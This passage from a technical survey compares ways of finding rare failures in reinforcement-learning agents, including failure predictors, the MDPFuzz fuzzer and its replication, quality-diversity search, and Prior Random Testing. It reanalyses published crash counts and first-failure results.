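After training, ranking 3,000 candidates takes about 30 seconds, and a complete run of 50 tests takes between 2 and 30 minutes. The hill climber needs 30 to 40 hours in DonkeyCar, with either DreamTest or a classifier. Many of the known failures lie close to the limits of what counts as a valid road, so it spends most of its time on changes it has to discard. With ten DreamTest models, the hill climber also found fewer than half as many novel failures as ranking.

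### Which earlier results hold up

The large savings that Uesato and colleagues reported do not depend on replaying starts from training. Their method ranks new random starts, and the humanoid's poses came from a set of about 60 million, so an exact repeat was unlikely. They also ran the final agent on every chosen start, so outdated labels could make the predictor less accurate but could not create false failures.

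Evidence also supports Indago's advantage over random testing, and part of it comes from Indago's own experiments. Biagiola and Tonella trained more agents in easier environments, such as a car park with no parked cars, so that replaying old failures would be of little use. They then started the hill climber from random configurations, which rules out replay. They also replaced the pass and fail labels with a measure of how close the agent came to failing, such as how far the car strayed from the middle of the road. The search found an average of 3 failures in Parking, 12 in Humanoid and 10 in Driving, compared with 1, 1 and 0 for random testing. This experiment did not include ranking.

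The claim that changing candidates works better than ranking them is only partly true. With one classifier and the corrected count, both seeded searches found more than twice as many novel failures as ranking in Parking, but slightly fewer in Humanoid. In the driving task, the genetic algorithm found 42 failures and ranking found 5 in Indago's experiments, but in this comparison the genetic algorithm found 0.4 and ranking found 4.2. Replay is the most likely reason for the reversal, given the 33 copies found with DreamTest, but the two studies also used different training logs, which may have contributed.

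Indago's diversity results are also less certain than they looked. Biagiola and Tonella suggested that failures from training are varied because they come from many versions of the agent. In Parking, replaying these failures covered 95% of the behaviour clusters, compared with 85% for the hill climber that started from them. Some of the diversity credited to the search may therefore have already been present in the training failures. The same doubt applies to Indago-Nexus, because counting clusters does not remove copies of known failures.

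### When the final agent fails in new ways

All three systems rely on past failures to predict present ones. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their method is not enough if the final agent's failures look nothing like those of earlier versions. None of the three studies tested this case directly.

The relabelled logs suggest that milder versions of the problem are common. During training, the agent had passed about 30% of the rerun configurations that its final version failed in Parking, nearly 60% in Humanoid and 44% in DonkeyCar. Some of these changes are due to chance, but the humanoid versions saved by Uesato and colleagues show that an agent can also become less reliable as training continues. A predictor trained on the log learns to treat these configurations as safe, unless failures on similar configurations raise its estimate of the risk.

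If a whole class of failures is new, ranking will give it low scores and seeded searches will start elsewhere. DreamTest's imagined agent also imitates actions from the training log, so it may behave like an older version of the real agent. DreamTest proposes using the real policy inside the imagined episodes in future work. Its tests on unusual configurations, such as parking spots absent from the training data, do not settle this issue because they change the situation rather than the agent's habits.

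A blind spot also distorts the estimated failure rate. The tester will rarely run starts with very low scores, so most estimates will miss the new failures and come out too low. Occasionally the tester will find one of these failures, and it will count so heavily that the estimate jumps.

Uesato and colleagues' humanoid predictor has some protection against missing failures from unfamiliar starts. It compares each start with the 32 most similar ones in the training data, giving more weight to closer matches. When none of them is close, the predicted probability of a fall moves towards 0.5. That is very high for an agent that almost never falls, so the unfamiliar start rises in the ranking and gets tested. This does not help when a new version of the agent fails in a familiar situation that earlier versions handled well.

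They also suggest running random tests alongside the guided ones and using the estimate from the random tests if those find several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as random testing alone. The random tests do not depend on the agent's history, but they are still slow to reveal rare failures.

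## Reward-guided mutation against random testing: MDPFuzz and its re-examinations

*MDPFuzz* introduced a fuzzer of the same name in 2022. The name refers to Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment. A tester only needs to run the agent and record what happens, without access to its weights or training log. The fuzzer changes starting states at random, then uses the observed returns and state sequences to decide which changes to build on. It therefore shows what local search can gain over random testing without a gradient or a trained predictor.

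### Choosing and keeping seeds

The search goes through these steps:

1. The tester draws random starting states to fill a pool of seeds. The original experiments spent two hours on this.
2. MDPFuzz runs the agent from each seed and from a slightly changed copy, to measure how sensitive the return is to the change.
3. It picks a seed at random, with a probability proportional to its sensitivity.
4. It makes a small random change to the seed and runs the agent from the new start.
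5. If the agent fails, MDPFuzz records the new start as a failure.
6. If the agent passes, the new start joins the pool only if its return is lower than the original seed's or its sequence of states is new. MDPFuzz then measures the sensitivity of the new seed and goes back to step 3.

The sensitivity of a seed s is the change in return R divided by the size of the change Δ:

sensitivity = |R(s) − R(s + Δ)| / ‖Δ‖

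Suppose a change of size 0.1 lowers the return from 280 to 250 for one seed and from 280 to 277 for another. The seeds' sensitivities are 300 and 30, so MDPFuzz picks the first seed ten times as often as the second.

This rule can help on the plateaus where greedy local search fails. In cart-pole, all passing episodes earn the same return, so a seed far from any failure has a sensitivity of zero and MDPFuzz never picks it. A seed near the edge of the safe region has a high sensitivity if the pole happens to fall in its changed copy. The search therefore concentrates on starts close to failures, even though the return has no gradient towards them. But sensitivity is measured from only one random change, so MDPFuzz also never picks a seed close to a failure if its copy happens to pass.

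MDPFuzz does not use the failures it finds as seeds, but the seed that led to a failure stays in the pool with its high sensitivity. The search can therefore return to that seed many times and find neighbouring failures.

### Measuring whether a sequence is new

MDPFuzz judges the novelty of a sequence of states using a density model of earlier sequences. The model gives high values to familiar states and low values to unfamiliar ones. Each check takes 0.25 seconds, however many sequences came before. In a driving task, comparing a new sequence with every stored one took 54 seconds with 1,000 stored sequences and 157 seconds with 3,000.

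The model has one part for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. Each is a Gaussian mixture, which here means a sum of ten bell-shaped clouds that cover the regions where earlier states lay. They combine as follows:

density = p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

The first term measures how familiar the start is, and each ratio measures how usual the next step is. A sequence of familiar robot postures can therefore still count as new if their order is unusual.

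A sequence counts as new if its density under the model is below 0.01. In an example from *MDPFuzz*, a sequence has a density of 0.008, so the fuzzer adds its initial state to the pool and updates the model. The update raises the sequence's density to 0.048, and similar sequences no longer count as new.

Real scores are rarely so close to the threshold, because the formula multiplies hundreds of ratios. Over 300 states, the product is about 2 × 10^12 if every ratio is 1.1, and about 2 × 10^−14 if every ratio is 0.9. Mazouni and Gotlieb found that most scores were either close to zero or extremely large, so the exact threshold hardly mattered.

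### The original results

MDPFuzz ran for 12 hours on each of five agents, not all of them trained by reinforcement learning, and found 598 failures in total. Two agents drove cars in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. The others steered an aircraft away from collisions (ACAS Xu), moved a team to a set of landmarks (Coop Navi) and controlled a two-legged robot (BipedalWalker).

MDPFuzz found far fewer failures with the density model switched off. In ACAS Xu, this reduced version found hardly any new failures after four hours and soon stopped because it ran out of seeds. The full version found 37 more in the remaining eight hours, seemingly because novelty guidance kept the search from stagnating.

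The experiments did not include random testing, so they could not show whether either version was better than no guidance. On BipedalWalker, 129 of 6,695 mutated starts (1.9%) failed. Kang and colleagues later ran random tests on an agent from the same public collection, trained with the same algorithm, and 1.8% of the tests found a valid failure. If the two set-ups are comparable, the original MDPFuzz hardly improved on random sampling for this task.

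### What the replication found

Mazouni and Gotlieb found bugs in the published code that cast doubt on the result for the density model. In Coop Navi, each episode overwrote its stored seed, so the pool filled with final states instead of initial states. In BipedalWalker, about a fifth of the mutations changed nothing. The code included a version without the density model only for BipedalWalker, and that version was slowed by calculating every density without using it. Mazouni and Gotlieb suspect that the original comparison used similarly slowed versions for the other tasks.

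They fixed the bugs and repeated the experiments three times. The version without the density model now found more failures than the full version in three of the four tasks, all but CARLA. In those three, it ran as many tests in less than six hours as the full version ran in 12.

They then rewrote both versions from the published description and compared them with random testing on seven tasks. Each method ran 5,000 tests, so a faster method had no advantage. Both versions found more failures than random testing in six tasks. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full one in every task, with 33% more in CARLA and 175% more in ACAS Xu, where the density model had originally seemed to prevent stagnation. Trying other settings for the density model did not change the conclusion.

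The density model was therefore slow and also appears to have misdirected the tests. One possible reason is that a new sequence of states can be safe, and each safe seed added to the pool leaves fewer attempts for seeds close to failures.

In the seventh task, the lunar lander, all three methods found about the same number of failures. This was the hardest task, with a failure rate of about 0.5%, so random testing should find about 25 failures in 5,000 tests. The start consists of only two numbers, the sideways and vertical parts of the initial push on the spacecraft. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped the failures with four million evenly spaced starts and found them clustered. A local search should have benefited from this clustering, and the replicators do not establish why it did not. One possible reason is that the return is misleading, since successful landings can also earn low rewards.

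### Keeping the best test case for each behaviour

Quality-diversity search uses novelty differently, by describing each episode with a few measurements of the agent's behaviour and dividing the possible values into cells. In testing, it keeps the test case with the lowest return in each cell. A test case competes only with others that led to similar behaviour, so a dense group of similar failures cannot take over the pool.

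Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, tested two algorithms of this family. MAP-Elites fills a grid, here of 50 by 50 cells:

1. It runs the agent from random starts and places each start in the cell that matches the agent's behaviour.
2. It picks starts from the filled cells, changes them slightly and runs the agent again.
3. If the resulting cell is empty, the new start fills it. If not, the start with the lower return stays.
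4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the tests run out.

The other algorithm, novelty search, ignores the return and looks only for behaviour unlike anything it has seen.

For the lunar lander, the behaviour was the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touched the ground. For the two-legged robot, it was the distance covered and the angle of the body. In the third task, a taxi collects and delivers a passenger on a grid, and the behaviour was the number of moves the taxi took to collect the passenger and the number it took to deliver them. The table shows how many more or fewer failures each method found than random testing after 5,000 tests.

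| Method | BipedalWalker | Lunar lander | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +30% | up to +206% | up to +12% |
| Novelty search | +56% | up to +152% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | +17% | about equal | −27% |

On the lunar lander, the guided search MAP-Elites found up to three times as many failures as random testing, even though it also relies on small changes and low returns. It probably did better because it chooses what to change from many kinds of landing instead of a few sensitive seeds. Novelty search also did well on the lunar lander, but its results varied much more between runs.

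The failures found by MAP-Elites in the lunar lander covered 189% more cells than those from random testing. In the other two tasks, no method covered significantly more. Even in the lunar lander, the failed episodes ended in states that were up to 30% closer together. The researchers suggest that the spacecraft first touched down in many different places but then often hit the same edge of the landscape.

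The number of failures found also depends on which measurements are used to describe the robot's behaviour. Across four sets of measurements, MAP-Elites always found more failures than random testing, by 11.5% to 30%. Novelty search ranged from about 20% fewer failures than random testing to 90% more.

In *Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning Policy Testing*, the 2026 journal version of this work, Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extended the method to environments with randomness. They run the agent several times from the same start and use the differences between runs to describe its behaviour, so the tester does not need to know which measurements suit the task. They conclude that quality-diversity search makes the failures more diverse without significantly reducing their number, a more cautious claim than the large increases reported in 2024. The repeated runs also mean that each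 test case takes several episodes.

### Six methods, 12 hours each

In July 2026, Kang and colleagues compared random testing with five fuzzers on MountainCar, BipedalWalker and CARLA. They ran each method five times in each environment, for 12 hours per run. One fuzzer was this quality-diversity method, under the name QDFuzz. Another was an updated MDPFuzz, which they used because of the replication and which apparently omits the density model. The other three were CureFuzz, which measures novelty by a network's prediction error, G-Model, which uses a diffusion model to generate starting states, and SeqDivFuzz, which ends an episode early if it resembles previous ones.

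They chose agents that rarely fail, so that the methods would have to search for failures. In 1,000 random tests, the agents failed 1.1% of the time on MountainCar, 1.6% on BipedalWalker and 7.2% on CARLA.

Checking each failure with a second policy takes one more episode, which adds little computation when failures are rare. In random tests, the second policy never failed on MountainCar or BipedalWalker, but it failed 2.5% of the time on CARLA. If all those failures came from starts where the tested agent also fails, the check would discard about a third of the agent's failures in random tests. The share could be larger for a fuzzer that steers towards difficult starts.

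Running more policies makes the check less likely to discard a solvable test. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) run several policies on each candidate and accept it if at least one passes. They also measure a test's difficulty by the share of policies that fail it, except that a test every policy fails scores zero, because nothing shows that it is solvable. With five policies, a test that four of them fail scores 0.8, and every candidate requires five episodes.

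For each method in Kang and colleagues' experiments, the table shows the average number of unique crashes (distinct, valid failures) found, the number of tests run, and the ratio between them.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.61%) |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.19%) |
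| QDFuzz | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.02%) |
| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.92%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.33%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.81%) |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in every environment. Random testing came second on MountainCar and BipedalWalker and fourth on CARLA.

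### Better tests or more tests

Random testing ran more tests than MDPFuzz in all three environments, so speed cannot explain why MDPFuzz found more crashes, although Kang and colleagues attribute MDPFuzz's success largely to speed. The number of crashes is the number of tests multiplied by the share that crash, so the effects of speed and crash rate can be separated. In the next table, random testing has a value of 1 in every row.

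| Relative to random testing | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz: crashes per test | 1.44 | 1.84 | 2.31 |
| MDPFuzz: tests run | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| MDPFuzz: crashes in 12 hours | 1.02 | 1.49 | 1.85 |
| QDFuzz: crashes per test | 1.32 | 3.08 | 1.36 |
| QDFuzz: tests run | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| QDFuzz: crashes in 12 hours | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.24 |

MDPFuzz found more crashes than QDFuzz on BipedalWalker because it was faster. It ran 2.7 times as many tests, although each QDFuzz test was 1.7 times as likely to find a crash.

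To find more crashes than random testing in the same time, a method that takes c times as long per test must be more than c times as likely to find a crash with each test. The time that guidance can add therefore depends on how long the simulator takes to run a test. Random testing took about 0.1 seconds per test on BipedalWalker and 18 seconds on CARLA. Adding a 0.25-second calculation, such as the original density model's check, would more than triple the time per test on BipedalWalker but increase it by only about 1% on CARLA.

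The CARLA results are also the least certain. MDPFuzz's crash count there had a standard deviation of about 160, or 55% of the mean. With only five runs, chance could explain its lead of 134 crashes over random testing. Its higher rate of crashes per test is somewhat firmer evidence, although that rate also varied widely. On MountainCar, the 2% lead in total crashes could also be chance, but the gain in crashes per test is clear. MDPFuzz is clearly ahead on both measures only on BipedalWalker.

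Even where MDPFuzz leads, the size of its lead varies. In another experiment, before fine-tuning the robot agent, Kang and colleagues counted 8,952 crashes in 12 hours with MDPFuzz, 4,399 with random testing and 2,418 with QDFuzz. The order is the same as in the main comparison, but MDPFuzz found about twice as many crashes as random testing instead of 1.5 times as many, and QDFuzz found about half as many instead of 0.9 times. Crash counts within a time limit depend on how fast the computer runs, so a fixed number of tests gives a more stable comparison.

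### How the searches slowed down

The same experiments provide some evidence of stagnation. Kang and colleagues also measured the area under each method's curve of crashes found over time, from which one can calculate the average time at which a crash was found. On BipedalWalker, the average was 6.0 hours into the 12-hour run for random testing, as expected from a method that finds crashes at a constant rate. It was 5.5 hours for MDPFuzz and 4.6 hours for QDFuzz, so both found crashes faster early in the run than later.

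Assuming a steady decline, MDPFuzz's crash rate fell from about 1,250 an hour to about 740, close to random testing's 670, and QDFuzz's fell from about 1,040 to about 180. A tester watching the rate could then have found more crashes overall by switching from QDFuzz to random testing halfway through. On CARLA, MDPFuzz did not slow down, and it found slightly more crashes in the second half than in the first.

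None of these totals shows how soon a method finds its first failure, which is the measure that Lin and colleagues use.

### When two crashes count as different

Kang and colleagues treat two crashes as different if either the start or the agent's path differs. They argue that a car can hit the same obstacle from two slightly different positions for different reasons, such as misjudging the distance or reacting too late. This is possible, but the rule also counts such crashes separately when the reason is the same.

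BipedalWalker is an extreme example. In the set-up that Mazouni and colleagues describe and the benchmark follows, the robot always starts in the same place, and 15 numbers set the terrain ahead, each standing for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. If the robot falls at the third position, most of the terrain beyond it has no effect on the fall. Yet the last 12 numbers can take nearly 17 million combinations, and each would count as a new crash.

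Random testing rarely produces such near-copies because it draws all 15 numbers afresh, but a fuzzer that changes a few numbers at a time can produce many. MDPFuzz's published algorithm also keeps random seeds from which the agent already fails. With a failure rate of 1.6%, that would be about 16 of the 1,000 initial seeds, and each could yield many crashes that differ only in terrain the robot never reached. Part of the 84% gain per test on BipedalWalker may therefore be an artefact of the counting rule.

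Kang and colleagues counted clusters of movements, which partially checks whether finding more crashes means finding more kinds of fall. On BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz found about 50% more crashes than random testing, but its crashes covered fewer clusters on average (13.0 against 15.8).

The contrast was much stronger on CARLA. MDPFuzz's 291 crashes covered two clusters of behaviour, while random testing's 157 covered 6.2 and G-Model's 188 covered 10.4. Random testing would have shown a developer more of the different ways the car crashes, although MDPFuzz found nearly twice as many crashes. Kang and colleagues warn that guidance by sensitivity may lead to local optima. If the search favours a few sensitive seeds, that could explain both the narrow range of behaviour and the large differences between runs, because the number of crashes would depend on which seeds it favoured.

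A cluster count of two is hard to interpret. The benchmark chooses the number of clusters with the silhouette coefficient, which measures how well separated the groups are and needs at least two groups to compare. No average in the results is below 2.0, and on MountainCar all six methods averaged exactly 2.0 behaviour clusters. A count of two may therefore come from crashes that are all alike or that vary gradually, rather than from two distinct kinds of failure.

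### Why the comparison leaves out value gradients

None of the six methods follows the gradient of a value function, so the benchmark cannot show whether a search that does would beat random testing or MDPFuzz. Kang and colleagues focused on fuzzers that need little or no access to the agent's internals.

Value gradients would also have been awkward to use in two of the three environments, because the test case is not an input to the agent's network. The robot's network receives joint angles, speeds and distance readings, not the 15 numbers that select the terrain. In CARLA, the test case describes the route, the weather and the positions of other vehicles.

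In MountainCar, the Q-network takes the car's position and velocity directly as inputs, so a gradient search would have been possible. But because only these two numbers vary, a tester could also cover the whole space with a 500 by 500 grid of starting states, which would take less than five hours at the speed of random testing.

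## Spreading random tests evenly: a 2026 comparison on rare failures

Crash totals over 12 hours are useful to a tester who wants many failures, but one who plans to stop and debug after the first failure cares more about how many tests it takes to find it. Lin and colleagues used this measure to compare random testing with five other methods on agents that rarely fail. Their own method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), needed the fewest tests in three of the four tasks. PRT spreads tests evenly and starts where a person would expect the task to be hardest. It uses no rewards, gradients or trained predictor.

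### Adaptive random testing

PRT builds on adaptive random testing, which software testers have used since the early 2000s. Failing inputs tend to lie next to each other, so passing inputs do too. If a test passes, its neighbours will probably pass as well, and the next test is better spent somewhere far away. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive Random Testing*, describe the original version:

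1. Run one random test.
2. Draw a fixed number of random candidates, often ten.
3. Measure the distance from each candidate to the nearest test already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest, then go back to step 2.

On 12 small numerical programs with deliberate errors, this method usually took 30% to 50% fewer tests than random testing to find the first failure.

The gain depends on whether the failing region is a compact block, a long strip or a set of scattered points. *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Cui and colleagues, 2023) tested a faster version of the method on simulated failures of all three shapes. For blocks, the method clearly beat random testing in up to three dimensions but did worse in higher dimensions. For strips, it had little or no advantage in two or more dimensions. For scattered points, it did slightly better than random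 testing at best in up to three dimensions, and mostly worse in four or more.

In *Adaptive random testing*, Arcuri and Briand (2011) ran nearly ten trillion tests on 3,727 altered programs and concluded that adaptive random testing is of little use in most situations. Calculating distances took so long that random testing could find failures in a few milliseconds, while the adaptive method was still choosing its tests. This objection is weaker for agents, because an episode takes much longer than a call to a small program. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, PRT and random testing each took about 30 milliseconds per cart-pole test, including the episode.

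### How PRT chooses a test

Finding the point farthest from all earlier tests is NP-hard in many dimensions but easy on a line. PRT therefore sets one number of the test case at a time. After a random first test, it repeats these steps:

1. For each dimension, it sorts the values from earlier tests and finds the widest gap relative to the permitted range.
2. It picks the dimension with the widest gap and places the new value there.
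3. It keeps only the earlier tests that are close to the new value in that dimension.
4. It repeats steps 1 to 3 for the remaining dimensions, using only the tests it kept, until every number has a value.

Lin and colleagues give a one-dimensional example on the range 0 to 1, with earlier tests at 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A new test at 0.5, in the middle of the widest gap between tests (0.3 to 0.7), would be 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. A test at 1 would be 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, so PRT chooses 1. It then chooses 0.5, because any test between 0.7 and 1 would be within 0.15 of one of them.

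PRT counts a gap at the edge of the range at its full width but a gap between two tests at only half, so it favours the edges.

Step 3 makes PRT cover combinations of values as well as each range separately. Without it, the cart's positions and velocities could each be evenly spread while no test started far to the right at high speed. With 99 earlier cart-pole tests, PRT keeps about 32% at each step, so it chooses the first number using all 99, the second using about 31, the third using ten and the last using three. For the humanoid's 47 numbers, it would keep about 91% at each step, so most of the tests it keeps are not particularly close.

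### What the tester has to know

The tester tells PRT which value in each dimension makes the task hardest. In cart-pole, these are the extremes, where the cart starts far from the centre and moves fast while the pole leans and turns. The extremes are also hardest for the strength of the initial push in the lunar lander and for the changes to the humanoid's standing pose. PRT already favours the extremes, so these three tasks need no adjustment.

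In mountain car, the hardest start should be near the middle of both ranges, where the car is close to the bottom of the valley and has no speed. Lin and colleagues handle this by rearranging each range. On a scale from 0 to 1, a value t becomes:

F(t) = 0.5 − t if t ≤ 0.5, and 1.5 − t if t > 0.5

Values of 0 and 1 both become 0.5, while 0.1 becomes 0.4 and 0.9 becomes 0.6. PRT's early tests at the edges therefore move to the middle. The formula only flips each half of the range, so the tests stay evenly spread.

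The tester also sets a confidence level, λ, which controls how closely PRT aims at the middle of a gap or at the edge of the range. For a gap between two tests, the distance from the middle is:

|1 − 2θ|^λ × half the width of the gap

Here θ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 1, the new value is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap. Lin and colleagues use λ = 20, which keeps the distance below a tenth of the half-width about 89% of the time.

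PRT chooses each test without using the results of earlier ones, so a tester could generate all the tests before running the agent and reuse them for other agents. However, PRT cannot follow up on a failure by testing nearby starts.

### Checking the random baseline

Lin and colleagues trained each agent until it failed at least once but fewer than 500 times in 100,000 random tests. They then ran each search method 20 times per task. The search methods' random choices differed between runs, but a test from a given start always had the same outcome.

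The earlier check of the cart-pole average against 1/p also applies to the other three tasks. *On the statistical properties of the F-measure* (Chen, Kuo and Merkel, 2004) shows that the waits follow a geometric distribution, so for rare failures the standard error of an average over 20 runs is about 22% of the mean.

| Task | Failures in 100,000 tests | Expected wait (1/p) | Standard error over 20 runs | Measured average |
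|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 226 | 442 | 99 | 492 |
| Lunar lander | 164 | 610 | 136 | 533 |
| Mountain car | 56 | 1,786 | 399 | 2,177 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 893 | 200 | 1,261 |

The first three averages are within one standard error of the expected wait. The humanoid's average is 1.8 standard errors above it, which would happen by chance about 4% of the time. This is not surprising in one of four tasks, but it probably makes random testing look slower than it is.

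### PRT, random testing and MDPFuzz

The next table shows the average number of tests each method took to find its first failure.

| Task | PRT | Random testing | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 63 | 492 | 2,341 |
| Lunar lander | 70 | 533 | 616 |
| Mountain car | 444 | 2,177 | 96 |
| Humanoid | 525 | 1,261 | 1,268 |

PRT took 87% fewer tests than random testing in cart-pole and the lunar lander, 80% fewer in mountain car and 58% fewer in the humanoid task. The humanoid reduction falls to 41% if random testing's expected number of tests, 893, is used instead of its measured average.

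PRT's advantage over random testing was statistically significant in all four tasks. In cart-pole and the lunar lander, a randomly chosen PRT run would beat a randomly chosen random-testing run about 89% of the time. In the humanoid task, PRT's average number of tests was less than half that of CureFuzz (1,117) and less than a third that of the quality-diversity search (1,789), but neither difference was significant. A few long runs can dominate such averages. The longest quality-diversity run took 7,992 tests, which alone added 400 to the average.

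More runs would make the results more precise. *A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) cites a guideline of at least 1,000 runs for methods that involve chance, unless the tests are very slow. With 20 runs, the 95% margin of error for random testing is about 44% of the mean. Reducing it to 10% of the mean would take about 384 runs, which is less than two hours of random testing for cart-pole and almost two days for the humanoid.

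MDPFuzz's lead in mountain car also leaves out some of the testing it required. Lin and colleagues gave it 2,000 random starts that the agent had passed, and its count of 96 tests apparently excludes them. Its reported average time of 4.7 seconds seems to exclude them too, since running 2,000 random mountain-car tests would take more than nine seconds. Adding these tests would raise its total to about 2,096, close to the 2,177 for random testing. At this failure rate, 2,000 random tests also have a 67% chance of finding a failure before MDPFuzz starts.

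However, the comparison may underrate MDPFuzz. Lin and colleagues used its density model in every task except the humanoid, where analysing a single test took 553 seconds. Mazouni and Gotlieb had found that MDPFuzz usually did better without the model.

### Flat, misleading and informative rewards

MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and the quality-diversity search all use rewards to decide which tests to build on. Lin and colleagues explain much of the difference between tasks by mapping the rewards agents earned from different starts.

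In cart-pole, all passing tests earn the same reward, so the reward landscape is flat. All three methods were slower than random testing, averaging 2,341, 2,183 and 1,617 tests. A search without useful guidance can be worse than random sampling because it keeps changing old tests. Small changes to a passing start usually produce another passing start.

In the lunar lander, rewards were a misleading guide to failures, because weak initial pushes, in the middle of the range, led to successful landings with low rewards, while the failures were in one corner. MDPFuzz concentrated many of its tests in the middle. The three reward-guided methods took between 567 and 616 tests on average, so they had no clear advantage over random testing.

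In mountain car, the car loses one point per step and fails if it takes more than 200 steps, so a successful run with a low reward came close to failing. Starting states with low rewards surround those that lead to failure, so a search that follows falling rewards can reach the failures from many directions.

Some of the humanoid's failures lie near starts with middling rewards, but high-reward starts also surround these failures. This may explain why MDPFuzz sometimes found a failure quickly but took 5,135 tests in its longest run. PRT's longest run took 1,461 tests.

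### Would a critic's gradient do better?

None of these methods follows a critic's gradient, so the performance of a gradient-guided search here can only be inferred. In cart-pole, an exact value function would be as flat as the return. In the lunar lander, it would probably lead the search towards the same safe but low-scoring landings. In mountain car, it would slope towards the failures and could guide a search without running an episode at each step. A more accurate critic would not fix the first two problems, because they come from the return itself.

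A trained critic may carry more information than the return, for example about falls caused by random actions during training. Suppose random actions made the agent fall after 50 steps in 10% of episodes from one cart-pole start, but never from another. With γ = 0.99, a fall after 50 steps gives a discounted return of 39.5, and a full episode gives 99.3. The average for the risky start is about 93.3, six points lower than for the safe one. Without the random actions, the finished agent might score 500 from both starts, but the critic's gradient could still point towards the risky one.

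Earlier versions of the agent could have a similar effect. But Uesato and colleagues trained a separate predictor on past failures, whereas an ordinary critic keeps adjusting to the current policy and may lose what it learned from earlier policies.

This extra information would be most useful where the return is flat. In the lunar lander, it would have to outweigh the misleading differences in reward between successful landings. A predictor trained only on passes and failures would avoid this problem.

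### Clustered and scattered failures

Lin and colleagues also mapped failures for agents trained with eight algorithms in cart-pole, the lunar lander and mountain car. In each task, failures of agents trained with different algorithms clustered in the regions where the researchers expected difficulty. If this holds more widely, testers could reuse their knowledge of a task for new agents. The maps are slightly biased, though, because the researchers made them with PRT, which tests those regions first.

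They also found scattered failures elsewhere. PRT reaches these only as it fills the remaining gaps, and simulations by Huang, Cui and colleagues suggest that even spacing offers little advantage over random testing for such failures.

The humanoid has too many dimensions for such a map. Testing every combination of only two values in each of its 47 dimensions would take about 140 trillion tests.

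### Prior knowledge or even spacing?

A theoretical limit helps separate the two sources of PRT's advantage. *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness* (Chen and Merkel, 2008) examined how much a tester can gain from knowing the shape, size and orientation of the failures. Chen, Kuo and colleagues explain that without information about where the failures are, no strategy can reduce the average number of tests to the first failure by more than half.

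The proof assumes the tester knows everything about a single failing region except its location. The best strategy is to place tests on a grid so that the region must contain one of them. If the region fills a thousandth of the space, the grid needs about 1,000 tests. The failing test is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, so the tester finds it after about 500 tests on average, compared with 1,000 for random testing.

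| Task | Random testing (1/p) | Limit without location knowledge | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 442 | 221 | 63 |
| Lunar lander | 610 | 305 | 70 |
| Mountain car | 1,786 | 893 | 444 |
| Humanoid | 893 | 446 | 525 |

In the first three tasks, PRT did much better than the limit, so even spacing cannot explain its whole advantage. In cart-pole, PRT saved about 380 tests, of which even spacing could explain at most 221. Even spacing probably contributed less than that, because in simulations its gains had disappeared by four dimensions. Most of PRT's advantage in cart-pole therefore seems to come from testing the edges early.

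Prior knowledge and chance are more likely explanations for PRT's result in the humanoid task than even spacing. Even spacing could explain it in principle, because PRT did not beat the limit, but a few hundred tests cannot cover 47 dimensions evenly. Even after 10,000 tests, Lin and colleagues' entropy measure was 14.95 for PRT and 14.69 for random testing, which corresponds to less than 1% more spread per dimension.

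The prior knowledge was useful even though it was only partly right. The cart-pole task is equally hard on both sides, but the agent failed only when it started on the left. About half of the early tests at the edges of the position range were therefore on the wrong side. In mountain car, the failures were around a position of −0.3 rather than the expected −0.5.

A method that strongly favors the wrong region can do much worse than one with no preference. G-Model, which tends to generate starting states near the edges, found a mountain-car failure in only one of its 20 runs. The other 19 each ran 100,000 tests without finding one. PRT is partly protected against this because it eventually tests the gaps left in other regions.

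Lin and colleagues used only one setting of PRT for each task, so they did not measure the two effects separately. A tester could run PRT on cart-pole with its early tests moved to the middle, which would keep the even spacing but remove the useful knowledge. The tester could also give random testing the same knowledge by drawing more starts near the edges. If PRT still found failures sooner, the even spacing would have helped.

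### Why the choice of measure changes the ranking

DRLFuzz's 60% lead in total failures does not show how soon it finds its first failure. Methods can rank in opposite orders on the two measures.

Suppose that random testing finds one failure per 1,000 tests, while a local search takes 2,000 tests to find its first but then finds failures in 20% of the variations it tries. After 5,000 tests, random testing will have found about five failures and the local search about 600, or 120 times as many. If all 600 have the same cause, the developer may learn less from them than from the five found by random testing.

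In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the quality-diversity search took more than three times as many tests as random testing to find its first cart-pole failure. It then concentrated on changing failed tests and found many more failures. It still missed a group of failures near the left edge where the cart starts with almost no speed. Lin and colleagues think that more tests would hardly have helped.

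The first-failure measure also shows less when failures are more common. The mountain-car agent that Kang and colleagues tested failed in about 1.1% of random tests, so random testing would find a failure after about 91 tests on average. Lin and colleagues' agent failed about a twentieth as often, so a guided method could save many more tests. Neither measure shows how long a method takes to find a second, unrelated kind of failure. PRT's 63 tests in cart-pole, for example, do not show how many more it would need to find a scattered failure.

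## Combining gradient steps, restarts and random sampling

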